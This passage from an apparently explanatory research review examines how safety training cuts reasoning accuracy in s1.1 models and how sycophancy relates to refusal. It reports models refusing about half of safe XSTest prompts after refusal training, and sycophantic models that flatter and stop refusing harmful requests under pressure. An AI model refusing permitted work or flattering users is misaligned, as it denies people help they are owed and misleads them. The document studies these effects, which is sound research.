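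Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite the DirectRefusal reasoning and refusals in its own words, then trained it on either the original or the rewritten version. The table shows accuracy in both studies. The averages cover different sets of tests, so they are only comparable within each model.

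| Model | Safety training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | None | 91.6% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 48.8% | 35.4% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 87.4% | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-7B | None | 81.4% | 39.9% | 57.8% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 10.2% | 25.8% | 18.5% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 65.6% | 37.9% | 48.7% |

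Rewriting the data prevented about three-quarters of the average loss in accuracy and lowered the average safety score only slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. It helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, raising average accuracy from 40.7% to 44.1%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a slightly different set of tests fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal and to 60.1% with the rewritten version.

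The *Index SLM Technical Report* had similarly found that a model forgot less when it learned from refusals it had written itself. But rewriting the refusals also replaced a fixed piece of reasoning with varied reasoning, so familiar wording may not be the only reason the model forgot less.

Xie and colleagues also compared the trained models' answers to mathematics problems with the original model's. As they added more of the original DirectRefusal data, the answers became less similar and accuracy fell. They argue that the shift in the model's output causes the loss of reasoning. But a model that stops showing its working will write different text and make more mistakes, so the shift could equally be a symptom of that loss.

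One of their experiments avoided the loss of accuracy. They trained on the rewritten data but allowed only low-rank changes to the weights, which restrict how training can alter each weight matrix. Average accuracy was 59.2% and the safety score was 98.7%. The same method with the original data left the safety score at its starting level, so that run seems to have taught the model very little. The run on the rewritten data still shows that safety training need not reduce accuracy on these tests, although the loss is inevitable under the 2025 survey's definition.

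### Lost ability, shorter reasoning or added refusals

The definition of the tax counts every drop in the same way, whatever its cause. To separate refusals from mistakes, researchers can split the score:

accuracy = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 40% because it now declines half the questions, its accuracy on the questions it attempts is still 80%. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report how often their models declined the reasoning questions or how much reasoning the models wrote.

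Training on DirectRefusal probably made the model refuse some mathematics problems. s1.1-7B refused none of the safe XSTest prompts before this training and about half afterward. But XSTest prompts are designed to look dangerous, and mathematics problems rarely do, so refusals alone are unlikely to explain the drop in mathematics from 81.4% to 10.2%.

Shorter reasoning is a more plausible cause, because every DirectRefusal example teaches the model to reason briefly, and training on the long reasoning in SafeChain reduced performance much less. Safety training might then have undone the habit of reasoning at length but left the underlying ability intact. If that were the whole explanation, the model should score about as well as its predecessor, which had not learned to reason at length. It scored much worse, 26.6% on school mathematics compared with 60.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Huang and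 colleagues' model also scored below its predecessor (32.5% compared with 40.8%). Refusals, badly formatted answers or damage to the underlying ability could explain the rest of the loss.

Even the scores from before safety training depend on more than ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% and its predecessor scored 57.4%, although s1.1-7B was much better at mathematics. Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, so some long responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

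One way to test for a hidden ability is to see how little training restores it, and Xie and colleagues did this for refusal. Reasoning training had lowered the average safety score from 82.8% in the predecessor model to 38.3% in s1.1-7B. Training on only ten safety examples raised it to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge already in the model. However, the ten examples also made the model refuse between 48% and 70% of safe XSTest prompts, so they restored its readiness to refuse without restoring its ability to judge when it should.

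Neither study included the same test for reasoning. If ten worked mathematics problems restored accuracy to its earlier level, safety training would probably have only hidden the ability. Failure would be harder to interpret, because relearning to reason at length might take more examples than relearning a short refusal.

*Tulu 3* compared models trained with and without safety data and found almost no difference in general knowledge or school mathematics. Its safety examples were part of a broad mix of training data. The large losses in reasoning models came from a separate last stage that contained only safety data, so nothing in that stage trained the model to keep reasoning at length. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

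### Shared weights and shared subspaces

Safety training can damage reasoning if both depend on the same weights. Suppose a layer receives the activation x on a safety example, and g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. One training step of size η changes the layer's weight matrix by −η g xᵀ. On a mathematics problem where the layer receives z instead, its output then changes by

−η (x · z) g

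If the inputs x and z are at right angles, the step has no effect on this layer's output for the mathematics problem. The more they overlap, the more the step changes that output. The effect of safety training on reasoning at this layer therefore depends on how far the safety and reasoning subspaces overlap, where a subspace is the set of directions that a group of activations spans.

The change also matters more in some weights than in others. If reasoning training has already brought the reasoning loss close to a minimum, a small change Δθᵢ in each weight i raises that loss by roughly

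½ Σ Fᵢ (Δθᵢ)²

where Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how strongly the weight affects the model's predictions. Suppose two weights have F values of 10 and 0.1, and safety training changes each by 0.2. The first adds 0.2 to the loss and the second only 0.002. Xie and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues (2025) that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. The method depends on the remaining weights being enough to learn refusal.

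Some evidence from models' internal representations suggests that knowledge survives post-training. Du and colleagues found that probes for true and false statements transferred well from a base model to its post-trained versions. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, confirmed Zhao and colleagues' finding that models still represent harm after fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests. Neither finding shows whether models keep their ability to work through a problem.

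Other evidence points to some overlap between refusal and the circuits for knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablating a refusal direction lowered reasoning models' scores on hard problems. The unknown-entity directions also interfere with attention heads that retrieve facts. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews the "shallow alignment" hypothesis that some post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds evidence for this hypothesis in selected models, but no evidence that core reasoning circuits are always unchanged.

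The two studies of the loss in reasoning accuracy measured only outputs, so they cannot show whether overlapping weights or circuits caused it. Researchers could compare the internals of the two versions of s1.1-7B, one trained on the original refusals and the other on the rewritten ones. Both refuse harmful requests, but one lost far more accuracy, so differences between their internals could help locate the cause.

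### Sycophancy and refusal

Sycophancy might lead a model to comply with harmful requests as well as to praise bad plans. If so, reducing it should also make the model refuse more of those requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 base models.

For each model, the researchers collected 1,400 pairs of answers to the same request, one sycophantic (flattering or too agreeable) and the other independent. They chose the sparse autoencoder feature whose activity differed most between the two kinds of answer. They then trained the model on sycophantic answers while adding the feature's direction to its activations, and stopped adding it after training.

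Adding a sycophancy direction during training can reduce the sycophancy a model learns. If fitting the answers takes a shift of 5 along the direction and the researchers supply 3, the weights need to learn only the remaining 2. In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. Adding a modest amount of the opposite direction increased it.

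Direct refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1% relative to ordinary fine-tuning in the largest model, and fell in the smallest. Random features sometimes improved refusal as much as the sycophancy feature did. The weak effect is more informative because harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of request used to find the feature, which should have favoured a link with refusal.

The results were different when the researchers added a sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers then made the models much less likely to refuse. In the largest model, adding the feature during training prevented about 95% of this drop in refusals, though this figure may be too high because Wang and colleagues chose which trained versions to report for this test. The result suggests that eagerness to please affects whether a model keeps refusing under pressure more than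 whether it refuses a plain request.

The researchers used an internal feature to change the training, but they measured the effects of that change only in the models' answers. They did not check whether the models recognised the requests as harmful or whether the refusal direction had changed. The experiment changed sycophancy and measured refusal, so it does not show whether refusal training makes a model less sycophantic.
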